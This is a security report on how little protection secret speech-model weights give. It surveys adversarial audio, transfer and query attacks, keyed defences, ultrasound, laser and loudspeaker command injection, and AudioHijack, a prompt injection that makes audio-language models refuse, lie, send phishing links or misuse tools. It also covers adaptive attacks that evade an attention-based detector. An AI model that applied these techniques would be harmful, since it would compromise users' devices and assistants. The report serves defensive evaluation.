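The weights of a speech recogniser are millions or billions of numbers that nobody could guess, so they look like a very long key. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) make this comparison in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. An attacker can choose inputs to a cipher or a neural network and study the outputs to find the secret key or weights. Cryptographers spent decades designing ciphers to resist this, but the designers of neural networks aim mainly at accuracy. The three researchers recovered a digit-recognition network with about 100,000 weights in under an hour, using roughly three million queries, which would not be enough to recover a modern cipher's key. This is weak evidence about commercial recognisers, because the network was tiny and the researchers knew its architecture and saw its exact numerical outputs.

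Even a maker that pays to retrain its recogniser after a leak may gain little. Changing a lock makes the old key useless, but old attacks may still work on a retrained recogniser because, despite its different weights, it does the same job and may make the same mistakes. Biggio and Roli report that attacks prepared on one classifier often worked on another trained on different data. Speech recognisers may behave differently from those classifiers, so a maker planning to retrain should test whether old attack recordings still work on the new model.

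The maker can encrypt the weights so that reading them requires a key. *TT-SEAL* (2026) encrypts only some of the weights of a compressed model, to save time on small devices. In tests on image classifiers, transfer attacks prepared with the unencrypted weights did about as well as attacks prepared with no weights, differing by at most 1.5%. Each speaker could have its own encryption key, but all the keys would decrypt the same model, so the weights would still be a design secret.

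### Defences with a secret key

Some researchers have tried to build a key into the model itself. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018), the method is public and only the key that controls how the system transforms its inputs is secret. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) adapted this approach to larger images. Its simplest version cuts each picture into blocks of, for example, 4 by 4 pixels. With three colours per pixel, a block contains 48 numbers, which the software shuffles in an order set by the key. The researchers train a classifier on shuffled pictures, and the software shuffles each new picture the same way before classifying it. Without the key, an attacker who has the weights should not be able to calculate which small changes to a picture will mislead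 the classifier. In another version, which encrypts some of the numbers, the classifier was still right 91.5% of the time under a standard attack that always fooled an unprotected one.

There are about 10^61 ways to order 48 numbers, too many for an attacker to try. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) got around the secret ordering without searching for it. They kept the classifier's weights, which the attacker is assumed to have, and trained a substitute for the secret shuffling step. Attacks prepared with the substitute also worked on the real system, reducing its accuracy under attack to 0% even though the key was still secret.

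Rusu and colleagues had also built their own keyed defence. They tried 100,000 random keys on it, and the best gave 57% accuracy, compared with 93% for the correct key. But the same kind of bypass still reduced accuracy under attack to about 35%. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, a 2023 paper on a later keyed design, starts by acknowledging that adaptive attacks can defeat the previous one.

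Trying wrong keys is only a minimal test, because it can show that wrong keys fail but cannot rule out an attack that uses no key. *Speech privacy-preserving methods using secret key for convolutional neural network models* (2024), which applies keys to speech, includes such a test with 1,000 wrong keys on a speaker-verification model.

AprilPyone and Kiya assume that the attacker never sees the model's answers with the correct key applied. That assumption would fail for a speaker company, because its servers would apply the key to every request and any customer would see the answers.

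The key is also slow to replace because the company has to retrain the model, and giving each user a separate key would require training a model for each user. *The Taboo Trap* (2018), whose detector looks for unusual activity inside a network, proposes a compromise in which a vendor uses one key for its mass-market product and another for its industrial one. An attack developed on the mass-market version should then fail on the industrial version, but all the mass-market customers would still share a key. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) also uses a secret string of bits that stays fixed once the detector is in use. By this report's definition, such secrets are closer to designs than to keys.

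### Choosing among models at random

Another defence keeps several models and picks one at random for each input. The secret is the choice of model, which nobody can know in advance and which the system replaces with every request. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues accept fresh randomness as a legitimate secret, as long as the attacker is assumed to know the odds.

Even so, the secret may protect very little. Earlier researchers had reported that a random choice between two models was about 15 percentage points more accurate under attack than a single model trained to resist attacks. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, traced this advantage to a flaw in the test. The standard attack looked for changes that would mislead the models on average, but a compromise between two models can fail to mislead either. When Dbouk and Shanbhag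 attacked the models one after another, the random pair did worse than the single model. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) later worked out when a random choice helps and proposed a training method that matches strong alternatives with a fraction of the computation.

Random defences also give attackers a reason to keep trying. If a defence blocks a particular recording with probability p each time, the chance that it blocks all of N attempts is

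p^N

If a random defence has a 95% chance of blocking a recording each time it is played, a recording played 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. A fixed defence that blocks 95% of recordings treats the same recording the same way every time, so repeating it doesn't help the attacker. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call the attacker's advantage from repetition the "Nag Factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They also made fixed versions of three random defences for image classifiers. Two were about as robust as the originals. The third was 67% accurate under attack, compared with 88% for the original, but rotating among three fixed noise patterns closed the gap.

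A limit on attempts would help here, as it does with the PIN. Allowing only three tries would reduce the recording's chance of getting through to 14%, provided the speaker can distinguish failed attacks from television noise.

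## Estimating how long a secret speech model protects

A limit on attempts slows an attacker down, but how long the delay lasts depends on what the attacker already has and how many attempts the attack needs. For speech recognisers, that number has fallen a great deal. Someone who wants a song that makes a smart speaker open the door does not need the recogniser's weights, only a way to predict its mistakes. The weights can therefore stay secret for years after their secrecy has stopped giving much protection.

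### What each kind of knowledge is worth

An attack on a speech recogniser is targeted if it makes the recogniser output words the attacker chose, such as "open the door", and untargeted if it aims only to cause a wrong transcript. Targeted attacks are harder and usually more dangerous.

An attacker who has the model's full internals can calculate how to change a recording so that the model transcribes it as a chosen command. A second of audio consists of about 16,000 numbers. A single calculation gives the gradient, which is a measure of whether raising or lowering each number would bring the output closer to the command, and by how much. The attacker changes all the numbers slightly and repeats the calculation until the command appears in the transcript. The attacker does this on their own computer, where the maker cannot see it.

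An attacker who can only send queries has to estimate the gradient. One way is to change a single number, send the recording again and see how the output moves:

g(i) ≈ [L(x + h·e(i)) − L(x)] / h

Here x is the recording, e(i) picks out its i-th number, h is a small step, and L measures how far the output is from the command. At one query per number, a single round of changes to a one-second clip would take about 16,000 queries. Attackers have found shortcuts, but *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) still lists two early attacks of this kind at about 300,000 queries each. Abdullah and colleagues point out that most commercial services charge for every query and that a long series of queries may alert the defender.

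If a similar public model exists, an attacker can prepare a transfer attack on it without querying the secret model. The maker then has no chance to notice the preparations, but the attack works only if the two models make the same mistakes.

Some attacks require no knowledge of the model, so keeping its weights secret does little to stop them. Ultrasound and laser attacks act on the microphone, and others exploit the published formula that most recognisers use to turn sound into features. Abdullah and colleagues list one, Kenansville, that needed 15 queries and a few seconds, though it can only spoil a transcript. With audio-language models, an attacker can also adjust the wording and tone of a spoken request. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) tested this on two closed models of an earlier generation, GPT-4o Realtime and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and got harmful answers 5% to 11% more often, in relative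 terms, than an earlier attack that altered the sound.

### Hidden commands with and without the internals

In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues tried to make sounds that a device would accept as commands but people nearby would not understand. They did this first without knowing the recogniser's internals and then with that knowledge.

For the black-box test, the researchers used Google's recogniser on a Samsung phone and an iPhone. They removed details from spoken commands that a recogniser probably ignores but a listener may need, and found by trial and error how much they could remove. Played from about three metres away with background noise, the distorted commands were recognised by the phones 60% of the time, compared with 85% for normal ones. Online workers understood 41% of the distorted commands and 81% of the normal ones. Results varied widely between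 phrases. The phones recognised the distorted "OK Google" 95% of the time and the workers only 22%, but for "call 911" the figures were 40% and 94%. The researchers had thought the distorted "call 911" was unintelligible, perhaps because knowing the answer makes it hard to judge what a stranger would hear.

The white-box test used CMU Sphinx, an open recogniser. Producing one command, "okay google, take a picture", took 32 hours of computing. The command worked 82 times out of 100 when played from half a metre away in a quiet room. Workers produced 377 transcriptions of the white-box commands, and one had the right meaning.

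The team improved its results by learning from Sphinx's internals that the system could recognise a speech sound from a much shorter stretch of audio than people need. Finding this out by trial and error would have been slow. Repeating the black-box method with Sphinx's exact settings gave no better results.

The two tests show that an attack worked more than half the time despite Google's secrecy. They don't isolate how much knowing a model's internals helps an attacker, because the recognisers, phrases, distances and noise levels all differed. The attacker also has to spend the 32 hours only once, since they can replay the finished recording on the same loudspeaker indefinitely.

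### The dispute over transfer

Keeping its recogniser secret would have protected Google much less if a recording prepared on Sphinx also worked on Google's recogniser. In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues tested whether such transfer happens, under conditions that should have made it easy. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech, an open recogniser, on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random numbers from which training starts. They took 98 recordings that all nine copies transcribed correctly and hid 11 phrases in them, such as "open the door".

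The first method produced 17,243 recordings that worked on the copy they were made for. None worked on another copy, and the hidden phrase did not even appear among the other copy's ten most likely transcripts. A second method produced 239,968 more recordings, and none of those transferred either. The attacks failed to transfer even between copies that started from the same random numbers, which the team attributed to small random variations in how graphics chips carry out the training calculations. On this evidence, keeping a model's weights secret gave real protection. Since attackers rarely have the internals of a product such as Alexa, the survey concluded that white-box attacks, which require them, were a minor threat to real systems.

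The survey also reports two cases in which some attacks did transfer between models. When the attackers aimed only for the transcript that the model ranked second most likely ("Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb"), 6.5% of the fainter alterations and 40% of the louder ones transferred. An earlier attack, CommanderSong, had also transferred from the open recogniser Kaldi to a commercial one from the Chinese company iFlytek. The survey suggested that iFlytek had fine-tuned the public Kaldi model, meaning that it had continued the training on its own data, and warned that attacks might transfer between models related in this way, a warning that has since mattered more than the survey's main result.

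In a second survey, *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) disagreed, arguing that the 2020 attacks had failed because the hidden phrases were too weak and too closely fitted to one model. They used one of the same basic methods on DeepSpeech but made the phrases robust to noise. Of ten phrases, each hidden in a two-second clip of a song, five also worked on Microsoft's commercial recogniser, whose design and training data they did not know. Through Microsoft's programming interface, 87 of 92 recordings worked for "turn off the light" and 13 of 59 for "open the front door".

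These results are weaker than they look. Chen and colleagues counted a success if the phrase was anywhere among Microsoft's five most likely transcripts, whereas a smart speaker would normally act only on the first. The 92 recordings were also successive versions of one attack, saved as the program refined it, rather than independent attempts. And the song was only about 2.4 to 16 times as powerful as the added sound, so a listener might well have noticed the added sound. But the generous counting does not explain the disagreement, because the 2020 survey had looked at the top ten transcripts and found nothing.

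The two surveys are compatible. Ordinary attack recordings made for one model seldom work on another that was trained separately, but a determined attacker can sometimes make one that does. A company that relies on secrecy has to worry about the second finding, because an attacker can discard the failures and keep the recording that works.

Abdullah then helped to explain when transfer happens. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, studied recognisers that first learn from large amounts of speech without transcripts, a stage called self-supervised pre-training, and learn to transcribe afterwards. They prepared 85 recordings on public models and fed them to 12 others, with the speech on average 1,000 times as powerful as the added noise. The results depended heavily on pre-training:

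| Models under attack | Share of the attacker's words in the transcript |
|---|---|
| Six pre-trained on the same kind of speech as the attackers' models | 50% to 81% |
| Two pre-trained on other or broader collections | About 20% |
| Four without self-supervised pre-training | Under 8% |

Olivier and colleagues then compared models of the same design with and without pre-training, and found that attacks prepared on pre-trained models hardly affected those trained from scratch. They think pre-training leads separate models to represent speech in similar ways. A command needs nearly every word to be right, so a result of 81% does not mean that 81% of commands would have worked. The study also tested only public models. But the 2020 result came from a type of recogniser that the industry was already moving away from.

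### Falling query counts

Attackers can also combine queries with a public model. The best-known example is Devil's Whisper, which hid commands in audio that sounded normal to listeners. The 2020 survey lists this attack as taking 1,500 queries and 4.6 hours, and working over the air at up to about two metres. The attackers used the queries to train a rough imitation of the commercial recogniser. According to Chen and colleagues, attacks prepared on the imitation alone transferred poorly, so the attackers combined it with a large open recogniser. This combination needed about 1/200 as many queries as the early attacks that had used 300,000.

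The sources disagree about which outputs the Devil's Whisper attack needed from its target. The 2020 survey lists only the transcript, but *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* lists confidence scores. *ALIF* (2024) also says it needed scores, and adds that most commercial services don't return them, which limits the attack. If Devil's Whisper did need scores, withholding them was useful, though not for long. *ALIF* names OCCAM, from 2021, as the first successful attack on commercial recognisers that didn't need scores, though it required many queries. *PhantomSound* (2023) needed about 300 queries (five minutes) to cause a wrong transcript on commercial services and about 1,500 (25 minutes) to insert a chosen command.

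### Tests on recognisers since 2025

Companies have since replaced most of the recognisers in these experiments, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. More recent tests still find that attacks transfer to commercial services. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) presents a privacy tool that adds sound to people's speech so that recognisers cannot transcribe it. The tool was highly effective against all four commercial services tested, while each of three rival methods did well against only some. *Selective Masking Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2025) reports an attack that transferred from an open recogniser to Microsoft Azure's.

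*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) tested whether recordings prepared on one version of Whisper, OpenAI's family of public speech recognisers, also work on another. Recordings prepared on the small version gave the large one a word error rate of 53%, or about one error for every two words spoken. The recordings also worked on recognisers outside the Whisper family.

Apart from the Azure test, these attacks were untargeted. They are a problem for a company that sells transcripts of court hearings or medical dictation, but they do not show that anyone could make a current commercial recogniser output a chosen command such as "open the door".

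### AudioHijack

The strongest recent evidence on targeted attacks comes from *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents an attack on audio-language models called AudioHijack. It is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model processes, in this case a recording, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. A user might ask an assistant to transcribe a meeting or identify a song without knowing that someone has tampered with the file.

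The attacker cannot see or change the user's request, but has access to the internals of the model or of a public version of it. The attacker alters the recording until the model starts its answer with text the attacker chose, such as a request to download a file, which the model may then carry out. To make the attack work for any user request, the researchers prepared each recording with many different requests and pushed the model to give more weight to the recording and less to the user's words. They made the alterations sound like natural room echo.

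Researchers tested 13 public models and six kinds of misbehaviour: claiming not to hear the audio, refusing ordinary requests, giving false information, passing on phishing links, adopting a strange persona and misusing tools. They prepared each recording using 100 requests and tested it on 100 others. The average success rate on these unseen requests was between 79% and 96%, depending on the misbehaviour.

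The average success rate was lowest when the model had to read the user's calendar and then email the entries to the attacker. One of the three models in the tool tests, Mistral AI's Voxtral Mini, often prompted the user for confirmation before sending the email, which cut the attack's success rate to 59%. Attacks on SpeechGPT also succeeded only 15% to 42% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its small vocabulary of 1,000 units of sound, compared with more than 16,300 in similar models, which gives an attacker fewer ways to adjust a recording.

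The attack also takes fairly little computing power. Altering 15 seconds of a one-minute recording took 32 minutes on two graphics cards and worked 97% of the time against the smallest model. Altering 15 seconds of a ten-minute recording worked 58% of the time, and altering 30 seconds raised this to 89%.

The researchers then sent recordings to three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral AI. For each kind of misbehaviour, they chose 50 recordings that had already worked on a local model.

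| Misbehaviour | Azure's Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral's Voxtral Mini | Mistral's Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming not to hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusing requests | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| False information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Phishing links | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Strange persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misusing tools | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The researchers could prepare the attack on public versions of Azure's agent and Voxtral Mini. They attacked Voxtral Small with recordings made for Voxtral Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a different, much smaller language model. Average success across the six kinds of misbehaviour was 74% and 72% for the first two agents and 45% for Voxtral Small. The largest relative drop was for phishing links, where the model has to reproduce an address exactly.

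The researchers had picked recordings that worked locally, so the table is a better measure of how well success carries over to the services than of how often a fresh attempt would succeed. They also sent the files directly to the services, without a loudspeaker or microphone, and did not test a smart speaker. The results therefore provide little evidence about a product such as Alexa whose models are not known to be related to any public ones. The team reported the weaknesses to both companies.

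None of the defences they tried was good enough on its own:

- **A warning in the prompt**, with examples of injected commands, lowered success by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour.
- **Asking the model to check its own answer** caught 28% of attacks, with false alarms on 4% of normal recordings. It missed nearly all the refusals, which look like something a model might say anyway.
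- **Hiding part of the audio from the model** and measuring how much its output changed gave error rates of 21% to 36%, when the researchers set the detector so that it missed attacks as often as it raised false alarms.
- **Distorting the sound** and comparing the outputs, an approach designed for speech recognisers, did little better than guessing.
- **Looking at the model's attention**, meaning how much weight it gave to the recording and how much to the user's request, caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct.

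The attention detector is by far the best of these, but it depends partly on attackers not knowing about it, so a company that uses one has another design secret to keep. The detector caught only 69% of adaptive attacks designed to draw less of the model's attention, and the change lowered the attack's success rate by no more than 10 percentage points.

### How a public relative exposes a hidden model

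Many companies build a private recogniser by fine-tuning a public one and assume that keeping it on their own servers protects it. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by fine-tuning four public recognisers, including two versions of Whisper, for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The attacker had the public original and never queried the private model. The attacker's added noise still raised the private models' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%, although the speech was at least 500 times as powerful as the noise. The weakness remained after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech.

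A simplified version of their mathematics shows why. If an attacker makes a small change δ to a recording x, the private model's error L grows by approximately

L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ ∇L(x) · δ

where ∇L(x) is the private model's gradient. The attacker cannot calculate this gradient and uses the direction that does most harm to the public model. If ε is the size of the change and θ the angle between the directions that do most harm to each model, the formula becomes

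increase in error ≈ ε × |∇L(x)| × cos θ

At an angle of 0°, the attack is as harmful as one prepared with the private weights. At 45° it keeps about 71% of that effect, and at 90° it does almost nothing. Fine-tuning starts from the public model, where the angle is 0°, and probably doesn't increase it much. Two models that start from different random numbers don't share a starting point, which fits the failed transfers between DeepSpeech copies. The formula holds only for small changes, but it shows how a company can give away the useful part of its secret without leaking any private weights.

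A private system prompt adds little protection. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) prepared an attack on Qwen2-Audio, a public model, with its standard instructions. When the researchers replaced these with instructions to ignore background noise, the attack still made the model answer "Hey Qwen" every time.

Companies can train a private model to resist attacks prepared on the public model it is based on. Nafez and colleagues' method reduced the error rate under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%, but raised the error rate on clean speech from 16.4% to 18.9%. However, an attacker who knows the method can use it to train a stand-in for the private model and prepare attacks on that. In the Polish and Portuguese tests, this raised the average error rate of the defended models from about 24% to about 43%.

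The TransferBreaker experiments, which were again untargeted, show that secret fine-tuning gives almost no protection against disruption. For attacks that aim to trigger chosen commands, the best evidence comes from AudioHijack. It suggests that closely related models are at considerable risk, and that the risk falls as the models become less alike.

### Estimating a secret model's useful life

A reviewer can estimate separately how long the secret would hold up each type of attacker and then take the shortest time:

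T = min(T_relative, T_queries, T_leak)

The estimate needs to specify the attacker's aim, because a recogniser may resist attempts to trigger chosen commands for months but not resist disruption at all. It covers only attacks that depend on how the model works, so it excludes someone speaking an ordinary command through a window.

**Public relatives** come first because they can make the other factors irrelevant. The reviewer should ask which public model the company started from, whether the secret model shares an audio encoder or pre-training with a public one, and whether the company has released a smaller version. If there is a close relative, T_relative is roughly the time an attacker needs to prepare a recording, which for AudioHijack was an hour or two. If that relative was already public when the product went on sale, the secret was already weak that day.

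**Query limits** matter most when there is no close relative. If an attack needs Q queries, and an attacker has A accounts that can each send r suspicious recordings a day before the company blocks them, then

T_queries = Q / (A × r)

If each account is limited to 50 queries a day, an attack that needs 300,000 queries would take more than 16 years with one account, but one that needs 1,500 would take 30 days. With 20 accounts, the second attack would take a day and a half. By finding better methods, researchers removed most of the protection that this limit seemed to offer against the early attacks. A reviewer should therefore use the lowest published query count for a similar system and assume that it will fall further. Checks for near-identical recordings help more if they work across accounts.

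**The detail of the outputs** affects Q. An attacker probably learns even less from a speaker that only acts or stays silent than from a transcript without confidence scores. A company should withhold scores that customers don't need, but attacks that don't use scores have been practical for several years, so withholding them should raise the estimate only modestly.

**The value of the target** affects how many accounts an attacker will open and how long they will keep trying. An attacker might make 1,500 queries to produce a recording that works on every smart speaker of one model, because it could be played in many homes, but few people would make the same effort to spoil one company's meeting notes.

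The table applies this to two imaginary smart speakers that can open doors. Both run their speech recognisers on the maker's servers. The last row is a rough judgement of how long secrecy protects against an attack using a chosen command, assuming no leaks.

| | Recogniser trained from scratch | Fine-tuned copy of a public recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Public relatives | None known | Anyone can download the original |
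| Query limit | 50 suspicious recordings a day per account | The same, but an attacker may not need any queries |
| Outputs | The speaker acts or stays silent | The same |
| Value | High, since one recording may work in many homes | The same |
| Useful life of the secret | Days to months, depending on the number of accounts | Hours to days if the attack transfers |

Even without a leak, the maker in the first column can shorten the estimated time that secrecy protects its model by publishing a small version of its recogniser for developers to build apps with. Attackers can start preparing recordings on that version the same day.

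## Finding the input channels nobody documented

Even if the speech model is secret, an attacker can also deliver an ordinary command, such as "open the back door", by a route the owner does not expect. Bispham describes an early case from 2017, when a spoken command in a Burger King television advertisement activated viewers' Google Home devices.

Viewers could at least hear the advertisement, but researchers have since sent commands by ultrasound, by vibration through a table, by laser and through a device's own loudspeaker. The makers mostly did not know about these routes, so asking engineers what they keep secret will not uncover them. An undiscovered route still has the main drawbacks of a design secret.

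### How ultrasound turns into speech

People cannot hear sounds above about 20,000 Hz, and recognisers do not need them, so voice devices filter them out. But the microphone and its amplifier are slightly non-linear, which means that their output is not an exact multiple of the sound that comes in. A good approximation is

output = A·s + B·s²

where s is the incoming sound and A and B are constants that depend on the hardware. The squared term creates frequencies that were not in the original sound. For example, two inaudible tones at 25,000 and 25,400 Hz produce a third at 400 Hz, which is well within the range of speech.

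Suppose that an attacker makes the strength of an inaudible tone of frequency f rise and fall with a speech signal v, so that s = (1 + v)·cos(2πft). The squared term becomes

B·s² = (B/2)·(1 + 2v + v²) + frequencies near 2f

The 2v term is the spoken command at its normal pitch, and the v² term is distortion. The filter removes everything near f and 2f, but it comes after the microphone and amplifier. By then the command is ordinary speech, which the filter is designed to let through.

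### Commands through air and furniture

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2017) tested inaudible ultrasonic commands on 16 kinds of device and seven speech systems, including Siri, Alexa and Google Now. Only the iPhone 6 Plus failed to recognise the commands, and even it woke up when the ultrasonic speaker was 2 cm away. An Amazon Echo accepted "open the back door" from 165 cm. The attack required a special speaker near the target, but a portable version added less than $3 of parts to a smartphone.

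The range of the inaudible commands depended much more on the microphone hardware than on the speech system. Siri recognised commands from 175 cm on an iPhone 4s but from only 4 cm on an iPhone 6s. Two iPhone SEs with the same specifications gave similar results, so an attacker can buy the same model and practise on it before approaching someone else's. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (Song and Mittal, 2017) independently reported success rates of 100% on an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% on an Echo at 2 metres.

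Turning up the volume extends the range, but loudspeakers are non-linear too, and at high enough volume they make the command audible. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) reports that later researchers reached 7.6 metres by splitting the signal across an array of speakers, and that audible by-products can reveal such attacks.

A solid surface avoids some of these problems. Yan, Liu and colleagues (*SurfingAttack*, 2020) fixed a $5 vibrating disc under a table and controlled 15 of the 17 phones they placed on top. The attack worked through metal, glass and fibreboard, and reached 30 feet (about 9 metres) along the longest metal table they could find. It still worked when they blocked a phone's microphone opening with cotton and tape, which stopped ultrasound sent through the air. They also hid a microphone under the table and told the phone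 to lower its volume, so they could hear it read out text messages, including one-time passcodes, without the owner noticing. None of five volunteers heard or felt the attack.

The two phones that resisted were a Huawei Mate 9 and a Samsung Galaxy Note 10+. To find out why, Yan and colleagues installed the same operating system on the Samsung and on a Xiaomi phone that had failed the test. Only the Samsung resisted the attack, so the protection probably came from the shape and materials of the phone's body. Nothing suggests that Samsung intended it, and a later redesign could remove it without anyone noticing. According to CPO Magazine's *Voice Assistants Have a Variety of Underlooked Vulnerabilities*, smart speakers such as the Echo do not appear to be susceptible to this attack.

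### Commands by laser

Microphones also respond to light. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) varied the brightness of a laser in step with a recorded command and aimed it at a microphone opening. The light generated a current in the microphone's chip, as if sound had arrived. The team still got a signal from the microphone's membrane after covering the chip with opaque resin, which suggests that the light also made the membrane vibrate.

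All 17 devices the team tested accepted commands this way. To pass, a device had to recognise four different commands correctly three times in a row. At 5 milliwatts, the legal limit for a laser pointer in the United States, a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus responded from 110 metres, the full length of the test corridor. At 60 milliwatts, most of the smart speakers worked at 50 metres or more, while the phones and the tablet worked at 5 to 20 metres. In a more realistic trial, the team controlled a Google Home on a fourth-floor windowsill from a bell tower 75 metres away, through a closed double-glazed window.

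The attacker needs a clear view of the device and fairly precise aim. The owner may notice the device's lights or spoken reply, although the attacker can first tell the device to turn down its volume. The attacker can find the microphones by watching online videos of people taking the same model apart.

Google and Amazon speakers let an unfamiliar voice unlock doors but not make purchases. An August lock connected to Google Assistant did require a PIN, but it allowed unlimited guesses, whereas Alexa limited them. A computer could speak all 10,000 four-digit PINs in 36 hours, at about 13 seconds each.

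Sugawara and colleagues reported their findings to Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, August, Ford, Tesla and a leading microphone manufacturer, and published on a date agreed with them. According to CPO Magazine, manufacturers usually respond to such reports by recommending an extra step, such as muting the microphone or setting a PIN, because a real fix would require new hardware.

### Loudspeakers as inputs

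A smart speaker's loudspeaker is shown on a diagram as an output, but it sits a few centimetres from the microphone, so anyone who can play audio through it may be able to give the device commands.

*Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) showed that an attacker could make a third-generation Echo Dot give itself commands in an ordinary synthetic voice, and confirmed that the method also worked on the fourth generation. The attacker could either spend about 25 seconds near the device pairing a phone with it over Bluetooth, which required no PIN, or publish a malicious radio app for Alexa and trick the owner into opening it. Amazon checked apps before publishing them, but a developer could change the code afterwards without another check.

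An Echo normally lowers its volume when it detects the wake word, which cut off longer commands. The researchers found a second flaw that kept the volume from dropping. With it, they turned off lights in 14 of 15 attempts, called a chosen phone number in 11 of 15, and bought something on Amazon in all five attempts, though one purchase was the wrong item.

The researchers also brought their own Echo into three households. In each home they paired a phone with it without anyone noticing, and later gave it commands from outside through one or two walls. Everyone in the room with the Echo heard the commands, so a real attacker would have to wait until the owner was asleep or out. One participant became suspicious and asked Alexa whether it was connected to something, but the answer did not mention the Bluetooth connection. Amazon rated the flaws medium severity.

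During the tests, the Echo sometimes stopped responding to a recording that Esposito and colleagues had used many times. They suspected an undocumented defence against replayed commands, and got around it by slightly altering the recording after each attempt. If they were right, this defence relied on obscurity and worked only until someone tried a few variations.

Xia, Chen and Xu (2023), in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)*, replaced audible speech with commands at frequencies between 16,000 and 22,000 Hz, which most adults cannot hear but ordinary loudspeakers can produce. An attacker can put the command in an app, a website or the soundtrack of a video. In one version, the device that plays the command is also the target. In the other, a television or computer plays the command to a different device nearby.

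The first version worked on 10 of 17 devices. It has to fit the command into the fraction of a second before the device lowers its volume (0.82 seconds for Siri), and the attackers could also silence the reply on only three iPhones. The second version worked on 16 of the 17. A Samsung television could control an Echo Dot from 3.5 metres away, but an iPhone XR from only 35 cm, probably because Siri also checks the owner's voice. Noise as loud as a busy café cut the second version's success rate to 40%. Saving the sound as an MP3 stopped attacks on Siri, because MP3 compression discards frequencies that people can't hear, but didn't stop attacks on the other assistants.

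McKee and Noever (2023), in *Acoustic Cybersecurity*, report that an Echo Dot obeyed an inaudible command in a YouTube video. They report a success rate of around 60%. The public catalogue of security flaws lists the weakness as CVE-2023-33248, with a severity score of 7.6 out of 10, and they described it in 2023 as unpatched. They also suggest that some eight billion devices could be at risk, but that figure comes from a forecast of how many voice assistants would exist and goes far beyond what they tested.

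The newest devices named in these studies came out in 2021, so the reported ranges and success rates are a poor guide to a speaker sold in 2025 or 2026, whose maker may have changed the microphone, casing or software. But a more capable language model does not make a microphone less sensitive to light or ultrasound, and upgrading the assistant on an existing speaker leaves the old microphone in place.

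### What filters and extra microphones have achieved

Xia and colleagues worked out why the iPhone 6 Plus had resisted both their attack and most of DolphinAttack. Its amplifier boosts sound less than those of later iPhones, and its output stayed proportional to the input up to 115 decibels, compared with 73 for an iPhone X. With so little non-linearity, B is close to zero at normal volumes and the command never appears. But the same amplifier kept the phone from picking up a softly spoken "Hey Siri" from 2 metres, whereas the iPhone X and XR picked it up from more than 5. Few makers would accept such a short range in a product that people talk to from across the room.

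Software can instead look for traces of the attack. Zhang and colleagues showed that a classifier could distinguish normal recordings of commands from those produced by ultrasound. Xia and colleagues argue that an attacker can evade such detectors by constructing the signal differently, and they propose a test based on the microphone equation. If the squared term produced the speech, squaring the high-frequency part of the recording should give something very similar to the low-frequency part. A real speaker's voice should not show this match. The test made no mistakes on 200 attack recordings and 100 genuine ones.

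That is promising, but the genuine recordings came from one person speaking 5 cm from one model of phone. Xia and colleagues reasoned that no attacker could hide the match, but did not report testing any adaptive attacks. The detector also needs the recording to contain the high frequencies. A filter that removes ultrasound would remove that evidence, so the method probably suits near-ultrasound better than the higher frequencies in DolphinAttack. Apple's 2017 "Hey Siri" system used 16,000 samples a second, which cannot represent anything above 8,000 Hz, so the detector would have to run before the software reduces the sound to that rate. Xia and colleagues could not try the detector inside a real assistant because the makers' software was closed, so secrecy hindered work on a defence.

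Most smart speakers have several microphones, so they should be able to detect a laser attack by checking whether only one microphone receives the signal, since ordinary sound reaches them all. In 2020 none of the devices that Sugawara and colleagues tested seemed to make this check, since hitting a single microphone was enough to send a command. The researchers also showed how an attacker might defeat the check. They sent commands to a Google Home from 10 metres using a converted high-power flashlight, whose beam was wide enough to cover all the microphones. They left building and testing the defence to others.

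Comparing loudness does not help against a device's own loudspeaker, which all the microphones pick up. Esposito and colleagues suggest checking direction instead, because a person's voice comes from one side while the device's own sound seems to come from several. They could not establish whether the Echo Dot, which has four microphones, already did this, but if it did, the check failed to stop their attack. A simpler defence is for the device to search the audio it is about to play and ignore any wake word it finds there. This should work well against ordinary speech from its own loudspeaker, but not against speech from a television.

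### Listing, testing and closing the routes

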